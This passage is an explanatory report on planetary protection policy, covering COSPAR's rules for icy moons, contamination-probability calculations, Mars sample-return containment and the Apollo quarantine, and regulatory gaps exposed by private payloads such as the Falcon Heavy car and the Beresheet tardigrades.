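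The temperature limit doesn't help decide how to handle samples brought to Earth, because nobody knows what conditions alien life could survive. Doran and colleagues considered requiring containment for every sample from an Icy World. The final policy instead uses six questions that COSPAR already applied to comets and asteroids, such as whether most of the evidence indicates that the body never had liquid water. A clear "yes" to any of the six exempts the sample from containment, and "uncertain" counts as "no".

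The new rules exempt missions already on their way or in advanced development. Doran and colleagues justify this by precedent, since earlier policy changes also exempted approved projects. The exemption is also practical, because nobody can clean a spacecraft after launch, and a new cleanliness requirement late in construction could force a redesign. It probably made the change easier to pass as well, because the teams with the most to lose had no reason to oppose it. The exemption sacrificed little protection for the two spacecraft now travelling to Jupiter, Europe's JUICE and NASA's Europa Clipper, because both already had to keep the risk of contaminating Europa's ocean below 1 in 10,000.

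### Why JUICE may crash into Ganymede

JUICE will end its mission by crashing into Ganymede, whose ocean may be about three times as large as Europa's. NASA destroyed Galileo to prevent a similar crash, but COSPAR's policy allows this one because contamination would take so long to reach anywhere habitable. A 2013 study by Olivier Grasset and colleagues found that, across a range of impact conditions, material from a crash would need at least 7,000 years to reach ice warmer than −28°C. The policy protects Icy Worlds for only 1,000 years. COSPAR cites the study as an example for other teams.

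Ganymede passes partly because that period is only 1,000 years. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions to Icy Solar System Bodies* (2012) admits that its committee chose the figure arbitrarily. The committee thought 100 years was too short and saw no sound justification for 10,000 or more. In 2000, an earlier committee had wanted to protect Europa's ocean "at any time in the future". Under that standard, a 7,000-year delay would not be enough to permit a crash into Ganymede.

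JUICE will also fly past Europa twice, where it must meet a stricter test. *The Jupiter ICy moons Explorer (JUICE) Mission* (2026) explains that the team avoided lengthy analyses by relying only on the chance of hitting the moon. If that chance is low enough, nobody needs to estimate how many microbes would survive. The team calculated the risk of impact for the period just before the two flybys and used statistical simulations to estimate the risk over 1,000 years.

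COSPAR doubts that many missions to Europa or Enceladus could show a low enough contamination risk for Category II. Europa may have pockets of water close to its surface, and both moons show signs of plumes, so a crashed spacecraft might reach warm material quickly. Mission teams will probably have to reduce the number of microbes on their spacecraft and look for the particular ones that could survive the journey and grow below the ice.

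The spore count that engineers use for Mars is poorly suited to this search. Rettberg and colleagues list several microbes that might be a problem on icy moons. One, *Planococcus halocryophilus*, comes from permafrost in the Canadian High Arctic and can grow below −10°C and in very salty water. It forms no spores, so the standard test would probably miss it. When they wrote, nobody had studied in detail how well it resists radiation or drying.

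### Multiplying the chances

A team that cannot make an impact unlikely enough has to estimate what would happen to the microbes. The usual method, the Coleman-Sagan formula from the 1960s, multiplies the number of microbes aboard at launch by the fraction that survives each danger and the chance of each event on the way to a habitable place.

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe two spacecraft that are identical except that the second carries its microbes deep inside shielded electronics.

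| Step | Exposed microbes | Shielded microbes |
|---|---|---|
| Living microbes at launch | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Fraction that survives radiation | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Fraction that survives the impact | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Fraction able to grow in the new environment | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance that the spacecraft hits the moon | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that the wreck reaches a warm environment within 1,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
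| Result | 1 in 100,000 (pass) | 2 in 10,000 (fail) |

On the first spacecraft, radiation leaves 10 microbes alive. After the impact the expected number is 0.1, and the expected number able to grow is 0.01. Multiplying this by the chance of a hit and the chance of transport gives 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit. On the second, 200 microbes survive the radiation, the expected number able to grow is 0.2, and the result is twice the limit. (Strictly speaking, the formula gives an expected number of microbes, which is close to the probability of contamination only when few survivors are likely.)

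The team with the failing spacecraft could fix it in several ways, such as removing four-fifths of the microbes before launch or choosing a trajectory with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the moon. Neither spacecraft would qualify for Category II as it stands, because each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hardware reaching a warm environment.

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built a full model of this kind for Europa Clipper because, according to *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (2024), a probabilistic requirement "demands a probabilistic response". *Rethinking planetary protection* gives the mission's estimated chance of contaminating Europa as 2.25 in 100,000, less than a quarter of the limit.

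### The case against multiplying

In 2012 the National Research Council of the National Academies advised against relying on such calculations. Its committee accepted multiplying factors together only where scientific data unequivocally establish each factor's value, statistical variation and independence from the others, a standard the data for icy moons do not meet.

The National Academies committee illustrated the problem with a worked example for Europa from the 2000 report. In it, the journey and the radiation near Europa together reduced the number of microbes by a factor of between a million and 100 billion, depending on the type. The resulting probability of contamination was 3.8 in 100,000, well below the limit. But many of the microbes counted as killed by radiation near Europa would already have died on the way there, so the formula counted some deaths twice.

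The number of microbes at launch is also very uncertain. Biologists have grown less than 1% of the kinds of single-celled organisms found in nature, so a count that depends on growing them misses the rest. If the starting number is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the final probability can be wrong by about as much. In the invented example, changing one row by a factor of only 20 turned a pass into a fail.

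A further difficulty is that all the microbes on a spacecraft land in the same place. Most of the survivors could reach the ocean if the spacecraft lands where surface ice is sinking towards it, but even a heavily contaminated spacecraft can do no harm elsewhere. The committee thought the chance of landing in such an active area was the one factor scientists could estimate with some confidence, because they could work from the geology.

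Juno shows how a team can benefit from this flexibility. The National Research Council reports that the mission met the limit only after the calculation included an extra factor for the chance that microbes would survive a high-speed crash into Europa. The factor was reasonable, since such a crash would kill many of them. But a team that can keep adding factors until the total falls below the limit is under much less pressure to clean its spacecraft. The calculation can also be too strict. A team that assumed every microbe could grow anywhere might face cleaning requirements it could not meet.

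The committee proposed a sequence of seven yes-or-no questions instead. The first four are whether the destination lacks liquid water, essential chemical elements, tolerable physical conditions or accessible energy. The fifth is whether the chance of the spacecraft contacting a habitable environment within 1,000 years is below 1 in 10,000. The last two are whether a lack of complex nutrients would stop damaged microbes from surviving, and whether five hours at 60°C would kill everything that could grow there.

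A single "yes" would exempt the mission from further measures except routine cleaning and, if the "yes" is to the last question, mild heating. Seven "no" answers would require baking the entire spacecraft, much as NASA baked the Viking landers. On this basis, the National Academies saw special concerns only at Europa, Enceladus and Neptune's moon Triton.

The questions avoid multiplying one guess by another, but a single mistaken "yes" can release a mission from treatment. A mission that narrowly fails every question must undergo the full treatment, with no credit for partial measures. The fifth question still sets a probability limit of 1 in 10,000. The committee kept this limit even though it found no recorded rationale for it and could not supply one. It defended the number as conservative but achievable, since Viking and Juno had met it.

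COSPAR did not adopt the seven questions, and its 2026 policy does not directly address the objection. The text suggests that COSPAR kept a probability limit because its aim is to reduce the chance of contamination that would harm later research, and a limit states that aim directly. A limit also lets engineers combine cleaning, steering and other measures, and redo the calculation when new data arrive. COSPAR asks for conservative estimates of poorly known values, which deals with some of the uncertainty but not with overlapping factors.

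The two-stage test nonetheless reflects much of the criticism. Its first stage is almost the same as the committee's fifth question and excludes microbial survival. A mission to Ganymede can therefore pass based on its trajectory and the moon's geology. The disputed factors apply only if a mission fails that stage, and those missions will usually be to Europa or Enceladus, where a mistake could do the most damage.

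### Restricted unless shown otherwise

Scientists can often judge from a distance whether a body is round and mostly covered in ice. The risk of contamination depends on whether the body has warm material that a wreck could reach, which is much harder to establish. COSPAR uses shape and ice cover to decide which missions must investigate that risk, so the rule can apply before there is evidence of an ocean.

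The burden of proof falls on the mission team, which wants access and already knows its own trajectory and hardware. If nobody knows enough about a moon to do the calculation, the restriction stays. Under the old rules, 19 of the 26 listed bodies were in the lightest category available to them because nobody knew enough about them. The new default also gives teams a reason to pay for research into the places they want to visit, and later missions can use the results.

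A broad class has the drawback of including many bodies that are probably safe. A team going to Saturn's small moon Mimas now has to justify a light category that was once automatic, although the National Research Council saw minimal concern there in 2012. For a dead moon, this should require some extra analysis but not a redesigned spacecraft. That is a modest burden for covering moons whose oceans nobody has found yet.

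A more serious weakness is that mission teams prepare the calculations themselves and have a strong incentive to find that their spacecraft passes. The agency paying for the mission often certifies the result, and COSPAR's Panel helps review a mission only if a state asks.

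## Martian samples on Earth

COSPAR's policy subjects every sample from Mars to restricted Earth return. This rule restricts a material rather than a place, and a mistake could harm everyone on Earth rather than just future research. Scientists can hold, test and sterilize a Mars rock in a laboratory, whereas nobody can clean or inspect a spacecraft once it is on its way to an icy moon.

Clement (2025) notes in *A case-based approach to backward planetary protection compliance* that no mission has yet made a restricted return under the current rules. He worked on Mars Sample Return, the most detailed plan for such a mission, in which NASA and the European Space Agency meant to fetch the rock cores that the Perseverance rover has collected since 2021. That campaign has ended, but its design shows what the rules require.

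### From Mars orbit to the laboratory

Engineers must first "break the chain of contact" with Mars. Anything that touched the planet, including dust on the outside of the sample container, must be sterile or sealed in before it reaches the Earth or the Moon. In the joint design, the lander would keep the container's exterior clean while loading the tubes. A small rocket would then carry the container into Mars orbit, where a European spacecraft would catch it. *Biocidal Conditions in Low-Mars-Orbit Can Inactivate Bioburden on External Mars Spacecraft Surfaces* reports that conditions there can kill microbes on outer surfaces and dust within a few Martian days, although scientists can only test this on microbes from Earth.

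Clement wanted officials to approve the return before the spacecraft left Mars, where it could still wait for a later departure. Once it left, it would be committed to a single delivery date. About a week before landing it would aim at Earth, and four days later it would release the capsule and steer away. Controllers would have one backup opportunity, a day and a half after the first. If they declined both, the samples would stay in orbit around the Sun. Since a formal review would take too long at that stage, reviewers would agree in advance on the conditions for going ahead.

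COSPAR absolutely prohibits a destructive impact on return, because a broken capsule could scatter unsterilized dust. NASA's technical standard accepts a chance of release below 1 in a million for each phase of the return, but does not require that figure. The project's engineers doubted that they could demonstrate one probability for every phase, so they set three standards:

- For hazards they could only analyse, such as stray dust, they aimed for a probability of around 1 in 100 million.
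- For the containers, they planned to show that the seals would hold in selected extreme landings, each with odds of about 1 in a million.
- Where weight or the environment put both standards out of reach, they would use the best available technology.

The last standard is the weakest, since the best available technology may still not be good enough.

COSPAR requires either proven sterilization or tests for life and biological hazards before anyone distributes any part of a Martian sample. If scientists find something alien that replicates, the material stays in containment unless they sterilize it. COSPAR concedes that a universal hazard test might not be credible, and expects more realistic protocols only once researchers have a Martian organism to study.

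In *Mars sample return campaign*, a NASA and European team (McDonnell, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-step protocol for deciding whether to release a sample. Scientists test whether it contains microorganisms and whether they could be, or recently were, alive. They start with an estimated probability and revise it after each result, using Bayesian statistics. As an invented example, suppose the chance that a sample contains organisms is 1 in 1,000 and a test would miss them 1 time in 100. A clean result lowers the chance to about 1 in 100,000. Someone must still decide whether that is low enough, and scientists can't measure how often a test would miss an unknown kind of life.

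### Which worlds count as risky

The six questions that COSPAR uses for small bodies and Icy Worlds come from a 1998 report by the National Research Council. Scientists ask whether most of the evidence indicates that:

1. the body never had liquid water;
2. it never had a source of energy that life could use;
3. it never had enough organic matter, or suitable substitutes, to support life;
4. it was hotter than 160°C at some time after its water disappeared;
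5. it has received enough radiation to sterilize Earth organisms;
6. equivalent material already reaches the Earth naturally, for example in meteorites.

One "yes" is enough to waive containment, so a mission could bring back uncontained material from an asteroid that baked after it dried out, even if the other five answers were unknown. The fifth question is a particularly doubtful test, because alien organisms might tolerate more radiation than those on Earth.

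COSPAR does not apply the six questions to Mars, though the sixth seems to offer an argument for exempting it, since Martian meteorites land on Earth. Fairén and colleagues, who wanted looser rules for rovers, note that any Martian microbes have been arriving this way for billions of years. But a rock that has been through an impact, a long spell in space and a fiery descent may not be equivalent to a core sealed in a tube, and even Fairén and colleagues want to keep the rules on returning samples.

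Samples from Venus and the Moon are unrestricted because both count as lifeless. The surface of Venus is hot enough to melt lead, and its clouds are largely sulphuric acid. The Moon is dry and airless, and researchers have studied its rocks for decades. *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11* describes scientists as very certain that the Moon is sterile. They were less sure in 1969, so NASA quarantined its first lunar samples and the astronauts who collected them.

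### The Apollo quarantine

The plan was to isolate the crew, the rocks and the spacecraft for at least three weeks. NASA and other federal agencies spent roughly $100 million on a Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston, according to Syfy. An interagency committee oversaw the precautions and was supposed to check NASA, but nine of its 17 members came from NASA.

Dagomar Degroot, an environmental historian at Georgetown University, has used archival records to show that the quarantine failed at almost every stage. The first failure was at sea. Under the original protocol, the capsule would stay sealed until a crane lifted it onto an aircraft carrier. NASA managers abandoned this plan months before the mission because the astronauts might suffocate or drown inside. They decided to vent the cabin during the descent and let the crew climb out in the Pacific. The astronauts vacuumed up what Moon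 dust they could and put on isolation suits, which apparently leaked. Any lunar microbes in the cabin could have reached the ocean before the quarantine began.

The laboratory was not ready either. Inspectors found 140 deficiencies in December 1968, and containment failed in every room during a simulation the following March. IFLScience's *After returning from the Moon the Apollo 11 crew quarantined* quotes Degroot's finding that officials had known for almost a year of critical faults in the autoclaves, which sterilize equipment. Nobody fixed them in time. Gloves tore, and one autoclave sprayed four workers with contaminated liquid. Deccan Herald's *Cosmic luck: NASA's Apollo 11 moon quarantine broke down* reports that a total of 24 workers were exposed to lunar material and had to enter quarantine. The protocol also allowed doctors to move a seriously ill astronaut to a hospital, which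 would have broken the quarantine in the situation it was meant for.

NASA's managers accepted these failures because they put the crew's safety and the landing schedule ahead of a risk they considered tiny. Some committee members complained to the press about the open hatch, but they could not stop the programme. Opening the hatch was defensible, since drowning was a real danger and lunar disease only a hypothetical one. NASA's public statements are harder to excuse. The agency maintained that it could protect the planet, and Degroot found that it largely hid the containment failures.

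No harm followed because the Moon had no life to release. Degroot writes that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed". The National Academies' *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) reports that many of the laboratory's scientists and technicians thought the Moon was obviously sterile and, knowing about the gap in the Pacific, saw little point in strict security in Houston. The National Academies thought a rigorous quarantine should be possible for Mars, with no Cold War race or astronauts to worry about, as long as managers could not overrule planetary protection for convenience.

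### China may be first

There is now a race of sorts to bring Martian samples to Earth, and NASA is behind. The estimated cost of Mars Sample Return rose to about $11 billion, and its expected return date slipped to 2040 (David, 2026, *NASA's New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed*). Another review concluded that the samples could feasibly be returned by 2035 for $8 billion. The Trump administration asked to cancel the campaign. Congress ended its support in January 2026 (Brown, 2026, *The programme to return Perseverance's rock samples from Mars was cancelled*). Lawmakers provided $110 million for future Mars missions, but none of it specifically for sample return.

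NASA will begin a new study in January 2027 and expects a final report the following winter. *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (Smith, 2026) reports that the team will consider whether it can remove "certain constraints" but does not list them, so it is unclear whether containment is one of them.

China plans to launch its Tianwen-3 mission around 2028 and return about 500 grams of Martian material in 2031. The mission has reached the prototype stage, according to *Tianwen-3 mission enters prototype phase, prioritizing search for Martian life traces* (Deng, 2026). Its chief scientist, Hou Zengqian, said in Xinhua's *Chief scientist of China's Tianwen-3 mission says search for signs of life* (2026) that planetary protection is among the main challenges and that he expects to settle the landing site by the end of 2026.

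The samples will go to a planetary protection laboratory in the eastern city of Hefei, where staff will unseal, process and sterilize them and assess the biological risk. China had not yet built the laboratory when Xinhua's *China to build planetary protection lab for Mars sample-return mission* (2026) appeared in August. Five years should be enough, but the Houston laboratory had trouble because its builders left too little time for testing. The announcement gives no figure for an acceptable chance of release.

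An official at the organisation that will help run the laboratory told Xinhua that China will follow COSPAR's policy. This is a public commitment, but the policy is voluntary. China's binding duty comes from Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, which lets each state choose its own measures. No foreign body has to approve the samples' return, although a serious leak could affect every country.

China has its own reasons to be careful. A leak in Hefei would threaten Chinese citizens first, and contamination from Earth could ruin the search for life, which is the mission's main goal. Two members of the COSPAR panel that endorsed the 2026 policy also come from Chinese space organisations. Much the same incentives have kept other space agencies compliant, but they could weaken if caution threatened to delay a historic first.

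### Samples and astronauts

In September 2025, NASA announced that a rock Perseverance had examined in Jezero Crater showed a potential sign of past life. The astrobiologist Chad Pozarycki, who had worked on the Curiosity rover's sample analysis team, responded with an opinion article, *A double standard about contamination is keeping us from verifying signs of Martian life* (2025). According to Robitzski's summary, *Planetary protection is keeping us from investigating Martian biosignatures* (2025), Pozarycki argues that fear of dangerous microbes makes returning the samples harder and more expensive than necessary, while nobody holds crewed missions to the same standard because that would make them too difficult and costly. Pozarycki warned that China would claim the discovery while Perseverance's tubes "gathered dust".

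COSPAR's written policy is that human missions do not justify relaxing the goals of planetary protection. COSPAR asks for a quarantine capability for the crew and treats pristine samples that astronauts collect at unstudied sites as restricted.

In practice, Pozarycki has a point. NASA has a full set of requirements for robotic missions but is still developing those for crewed ones. Its planetary protection office acknowledges that astronauts "will inevitably be exposed" to Martian material and that NASA wants them to return to Earth. If a sample container fails and sterilization is impossible, COSPAR calls for abandoning the spacecraft. No government would do that to a crew, and Apollo suggests that astronauts' lives will take priority over quarantine if the two conflict. Isaacman's directive of September 2026, which Cowing reproduced, does not help because it deals with contamination of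 other worlds and sets no terms for returning samples or people.

But one could equally conclude from this inconsistency that NASA should hold crews to stricter rules, or should not send them until it has studied some samples. Some scientists who want people to go to Mars support studying samples first. *Utilizing Martian samples for future planetary exploration* treats returned samples as a way to identify hazards before astronauts meet them. *Martian samples hazards and biosecurity between science and bioethics* (2025), a letter about that paper, urged precaution over the Perseverance samples. Whetsel, Levine and colleagues, who wrote the original paper, agreed in *Reply to Siqueira-Batista and Gómez* (2025). They endorse "assured containment" of all unsterilized Martian material until scientists better understand the chance that it contains unknown microbes.

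That exchange took place months before Pozarycki's article, so it does not address the costs he complains about. One proposal in an earlier Scientific American debate was to build the simplest possible receiving facility, which would check that the samples were safe and then send them to existing laboratories. John Rummel, the former NASA planetary protection officer, agreed that simplicity would save time, but he thought such a basic facility might be unable to establish whether the samples held life. He also denied that anyone knew enough about Mars to quantify the risk. The published totals for Mars Sample Return do not show how much containment added to the cost, so it is also unknown how much money a simpler facility would save.

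### Holding a material and guarding a place

A restricted sample arrives on a known spacecraft on a known date and goes to one building. Officials there can keep it sealed for years while tests improve, or release one tube and hold back the next. They can also sterilize part of it, which may damage biological evidence but lets geologists start work. Nobody has such control over a Special Region or an icy moon. Any operator with a capable spacecraft can get there, no one is on site to stop it, and contamination may go unnoticed for decades.

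Having one point of entry makes a restriction much easier to enforce, but it also makes a failure there more serious. In 1969 the agency in charge of the quarantine was also the one that most wanted the mission to go ahead. China will be in the same position in 2031, and so will NASA if it revives its own plans. The Earth also has a point of entry for each country that brings samples home, and careful containment in one country does not protect it from a leak in another.

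*Mars samples should be quarantined on the moon first* (cislunarspace.cn, 2026) reports a proposal to quarantine Martian samples on the Moon before bringing them to Earth. The distance would give Earth's biosphere an extra barrier if a container leaked. But COSPAR also protects the Moon from Martian material, and a leak in a lunar laboratory could mean quarantine for everyone returning to Earth.

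## Private payloads: the Falcon Heavy car and the Beresheet tardigrades

Government space agencies ran nearly all the missions described so far, and they have a reason to be careful because they have their own research to protect. A private operator may not. In 2018 a company launched a car onto an orbit that crosses Mars's, and NASA learned of the destination from Twitter. The following year a private lander took thousands of microscopic animals to the Moon, and the public learned of them only after the lander had crashed. Neither flight is known to have done any harm, but each exposed weaknesses in how the United States supervises private missions.

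### A car on a Mars-crossing orbit

A company needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch a rocket from the United States. As part of its decision, the FAA does a payload review to check whether the cargo would endanger public safety, property, national security, foreign policy or the country's international obligations. It consults other agencies, which is why NASA commented on the first flight of SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket.

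NASA sent its first response in August 2017, according to an appendix to the National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018). By then it had received only a general description of the payload and trajectory, which did not refer directly to Mars. On 1 December Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, wrote on Twitter that the rocket would carry his Tesla Roadster and that the "destination is Mars orbit". NASA then asked the FAA and SpaceX how the company planned to deal with planetary protection.

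SpaceX replied that the mission included no flyby, orbiter or lander for any target body. The car would circle the Sun on a path that crosses the orbit of Mars. If it had been going into orbit around Mars, COSPAR's limits on accidental impacts would have applied. But neither NASA's policy nor COSPAR's covers a spacecraft that does not encounter another body, so a company can send hardware across the orbit of Mars without the mission falling into any planetary protection category.

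NASA tried to check the risk of the car hitting Mars, using limited trajectory data that SpaceX had sent through the FAA. It projected the car's path, mainly to see whether the car immediately threatened NASA's own spacecraft, but could not turn the results into a standard estimate of the probability of a Mars impact. On 22 January 2018 NASA told the FAA that it could not confirm this probability, but that SpaceX's information implied consistency with international guidelines. The FAA issued the licence on 2 February, and the rocket flew four days later.

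Nobody seems to have addressed the contamination risk from the car itself. *Don't Mind the Gap* (Tenorio, 2022) quotes NASA's planetary protection officer at the time as saying that the agency's role "was little or nothing" and reports that the mission had no planetary protection plan. The licence called the car a "mass simulator", dead weight that stands in for a real payload on a test flight. Public records do not show what, if anything, SpaceX told the FAA about contamination.

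The danger to Mars was probably tiny. Projections cited by Tenorio suggest the car could last more than 15 million years in space, far beyond COSPAR's 50-year protection period for Mars. Still, NASA had no number to compare with COSPAR's limit of 1 in 10,000 for launch vehicles on Mars missions. NASA's account shows why such long projections are useful with the example of an object that astronomers mistook for a new asteroid in 2002. It was the third stage of the rocket that launched Apollo 12, which moves between orbits around the Earth and the Sun on a 40-year cycle and could eventually fall back into the atmosphere.

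The National Academies learned of these exchanges after releasing their report, and they printed NASA's account unedited. An official in NASA's planetary protection office wrote the account, and SpaceX and the FAA agreed to it, so it is probably reliable on dates but less likely to include any disagreement among the parties.

### Tardigrades on the Moon

SpaceIL, an Israeli non-profit, built a small lunar lander called Beresheet. SpaceX launched it on 21 February 2019, and it crashed on the Moon on 11 April. National Geographic's *First privately funded moon lander crash-lands* described its cargo as two scientific instruments and a digital time capsule that included a "lunar library". The library came from the Arch Mission Foundation, which sends archives of human knowledge into space as a backup in case of catastrophe.

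In August, Wired magazine reported that the library also held human DNA and tardigrades, tiny animals that can survive drying out by almost shutting down their metabolism. The foundation had added them only a few weeks before launch, according to Live Science's *Thousands of Tardigrades Stranded on the Moon After Lunar Lander Crash*. It sealed some in resin and poured thousands more onto the sticky tape that held the archive in place. (Tenorio gives a figure of 30 million tardigrades, probably by confusion with the archive's 30 million pages.)

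The foundation apparently told neither SpaceIL nor the FAA about the tardigrades. The evidence that they were aboard is largely the word of the foundation's co-founder, Nova Spivack, since nobody can inspect the wreck. The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 2)* said at the time that Spivack's story seemed to be "continually changing".

The space lawyer Laura Montgomery obtained the FAA's payload review through a freedom of information request and discussed it in Ground Based Space Matters' *No Tardigrades Here*. SpaceIL had told the FAA about its hazardous materials and its plans to land, send back images and measure magnetism, and had placed the mission in Category II. The FAA planned to monitor SpaceIL before launch to verify "the execution of contamination control measures" rather than rely entirely on paperwork. If the monitoring took place, it did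 not reveal the tardigrades.

The timing may partly explain this failure. The FAA's letter approving the payload appears to date from July 2018, about seven months before launch and well before the foundation added the animals. Early approval helps a company that is still arranging its launch, but it depends on someone reporting later changes.

### What rule the foundation broke

The tardigrades probably did not break any rule against contaminating the Moon, because no such rule existed. Missions to the Moon belong to Category II. *Anything to declare?* (Caplin, 2019) describes the category's requirements as "rudimentary paperwork" and concludes that the tardigrades did not directly breach them. Caplin, an astrobiologist at the European Space Agency, also saw little danger. The animals would need water to revive, would almost certainly die without protection from ultraviolet light, and would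 have nothing to eat. Later research suggests that the crash probably killed them.

The National Academies' *The Private Sector and Planetary Protection Policy Development* explains that the paperwork did include an inventory of organic materials. Tardigrades, DNA and resin would seem to belong on that list, so the failure was one of disclosure. The foundation could probably have sent the same cargo openly. A NASA review board later concluded that a payload licence "would have been readily granted" if someone had reported the tardigrades.

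The Space Review argues that the silence may have broken US law. An applicant must give the FAA an accurate and complete record and report any changes to it. Federal law also makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and wilfully conceal a material fact from the government. In the essay's example, an engineer who tapes down a component to control its temperature has nothing to report, whereas a scientist who puts biological material in the tape has changed what the payload is for.

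A prosecutor would have had trouble proving that the omission was "material". The regulation then in force listed eight kinds of information to submit, including hazardous and radioactive substances, but did not mention organisms. The review board's conclusion also suggests that the missing fact would not have changed the decision. The Space Review argues that government agencies should judge whether such a fact matters, and that the foundation made that judgement for them by saying nothing. This is a persuasive policy argument, but it doesn't settle whether anyone committed an offence.

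It is also unclear whom the FAA could have punished. SpaceX held the launch licence and was responsible for the accuracy of its application, but it apparently did not know about the tardigrades. The foundation knew but had no licence for the FAA to suspend. The review board recommended sanctions for breaches of planetary protection reporting requirements, but no agency is known to have penalised anyone over Beresheet.

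### Who supervises a spacecraft after launch

Even with better disclosure, the FAA would have had no power over what happened on the Moon. In 1997 a committee of the House of Representatives stated that the agency had no authority over activities between the end of launch and the start of re-entry. The FAA can refuse to let a payload fly, but it cannot control what the operator does with it in space. Other agencies regulate particular activities, such as radio transmissions and observation of the Earth from space.

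A company can therefore go far beyond the Moon without any agency having clear responsibility for its conduct there. AstroForge, a start-up that hopes to mine asteroids, needed a licence from the Federal Communications Commission for its spacecraft to communicate with the ground. Its chief executive called the licence "our last gate to fly", according to Payload's *AstroForge Picks Up First Commercial Deep Space License*.

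Before either incident, the FAA had concluded that it might need additional authority to evaluate future missions. According to the National Academies, it reached that conclusion through its review of the first commercial payload intended to land on the Moon, a small robotic craft from Moon Express that it approved in July 2016.

NASA has the scientific expertise but is not a regulator. Outside its contracts, it places weaker conditions on the companies it supports. Harris (2023), in *Regulating Biological Contamination at the Final Frontier*, explains that a company using NASA resources for its own mission need only make "reasonable efforts" to follow measures generally consistent with COSPAR's or NASA's. A company that uses no NASA resources doesn't have this duty. Harris adds that the main US law on environmental review could cover material brought to Earth but does not extend to contamination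 of other planets.

The FAA can ask NASA for advice during a payload review. Tenorio points out that the agency has to consult NASA on planetary protection only if it identifies a concern, and that it lacks the specialists who would recognise one. The FAA also assumes from the start that it will approve a payload, according to The Space Review. NASA was already involved in the Falcon Heavy review but still needed Musk's announcement to know what to ask about.

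The National Academies concluded in 2018 that this gap in the law was a problem for US compliance with Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which requires continuing supervision of private missions. Tenorio gives the example of a private tourist flight around the Moon that dumps human waste there. The operator of a NASA-affiliated mission would have to list the biological material it left behind, but the FAA might have no say over a purely private flight unless it had put a condition in the launch licence.

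Montgomery doubts that the treaty requires companies to control microbes. She argues that Article IX's rule on harmful contamination applies to governments, has no direct force in US law until Congress decides how to implement it, and need not cover microbes. She also notes that Congress has told NASA to encourage people to live in space and on Mars, which is hard to do without bringing microbes.

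Her point about Congress is the strongest. It means a company could lawfully do something for which the United States would have to answer internationally. But Article IX's naming only governments matters less than she suggests, because Article VI extends the treaty's duties to private missions through their governments. The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 3)* traces this arrangement to a compromise in the treaty negotiations. The Soviet Union did not want private activity in space but accepted it on the condition that states would be directly responsible for it.

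### American attempts to close the gap

In 2016 the White House science office proposed that Congress let the Department of Transportation authorize private missions, with advice from other agencies. The House instead passed a bill in April 2018 that would have given the job to the Department of Commerce, but the Senate did not act on it. Also in 2018, the National Academies called for legislation to put a suitable agency in charge, and for government and private missions to Mars to meet the same planetary protection requirements.

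Tenorio suggested that the FAA could act without Congress by writing planetary protection requirements into its licences. The FAA has used licence terms for related purposes. For example, SpaceX's licence to bring its Dragon capsule back to Earth requires the company to report, within three weeks of each re-entry, any anomalies that could affect public safety or the environment.

The latest plan is much lighter. In August 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to design a process for authorizing activities that existing rules do not clearly cover. The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026), published in March, proposes a voluntary "Space Commerce Certification" for companies. The office would normally decide within 120 days, or 180 if agencies disagreed, and would have to approve an application unless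 it found one of four grounds for denial. After approval, it could supervise a company through periodic statements and limited reporting, and look more closely if something seemed wrong.

The proposal does not mention contamination or planetary protection. Only its general references to international obligations could cover them, since one ground for denial is that a mission could cause the United States to violate those obligations. The office would assign those obligations to the State Department, while NASA would review applications for the safety of government space operations. Applicants would have to describe what their spacecraft is made of and promise that it carries no weapons, but they would not have to disclose whether it carries anything alive.

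To impose a condition, an agency would have to show that the risk was "specific and compelling" and that no less restrictive measure would work. A general concern would not be enough to block certification. COSPAR's rules for Icy Worlds place the burden of proof on the mission instead. NASA could not have met the proposed standard for Musk's car because it lacked the data to calculate the risk.

The office also suggests that the FAA accept the certification as proof that a payload is consistent with the country's international obligations, so other agencies would not need to review it separately. This would spare companies some duplicated paperwork, but it would also remove the procedure through which NASA learned about the Falcon Heavy launch, unless the new review gave NASA an equivalent opportunity to ask about contamination.

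*U.S. Space Dominance* (Inman, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 the office invited companies to express interest in a pilot of the idea, with a deadline of 5 October. On the same day Trump announced a National Space Transportation Policy that anticipates more than 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030. The Department of Transportation expects the FAA to license 10,000 by 2035, compared with 217 commercial launches from the United States in 2025. In July the FAA proposed waiving several statutes, mostly environmental ones, when it licenses launches, re-entries and spaceports.

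Few of those flights will leave Earth orbit, so the totals are a poor measure of the risk to other worlds. But with so many flights, officials may have little time for each payload, and someone would still have to notice the occasional mission that needs more than a routine check.

### The British alternative

Britain has tied planetary protection to a licence that operators need anyway. In May 2025 the UK Space Agency published a technical framework for companies seeking an operator licence for any mission that interacts with another body in the Solar System. According to the agency's *Protecting our Planet* (2026), applicants assess their own missions, and an advisory panel helps the Civil Aviation Authority decide which category and requirements apply. The panel has 15 members from government, universities and industry.

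Early in 2026 the panel received its first plan from a British company, for a commercial lunar mission. It has also pressed COSPAR to clarify ambiguous lunar requirements, and the UK Space Agency says this led to changes in the 2026 policy. Companies can therefore take complaints about unclear rules to a panel that has some influence over those rules.

The framework is guidance to use alongside existing law, and one unfinished application is little evidence of how well it works. Still, the British regulator can withhold a licence and consult scientists, so it has the authority and expertise that are missing in the United States. But because it relies on operators to assess their own missions, the problem on Beresheet could recur, since an operator can't report cargo that a supplier has hidden from it.

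| Gap | What happened | US certification proposal | British framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late information | NASA learned where the car was going about two months before launch | Certified companies must report material changes | Applicants assess planetary protection when they seek a licence |
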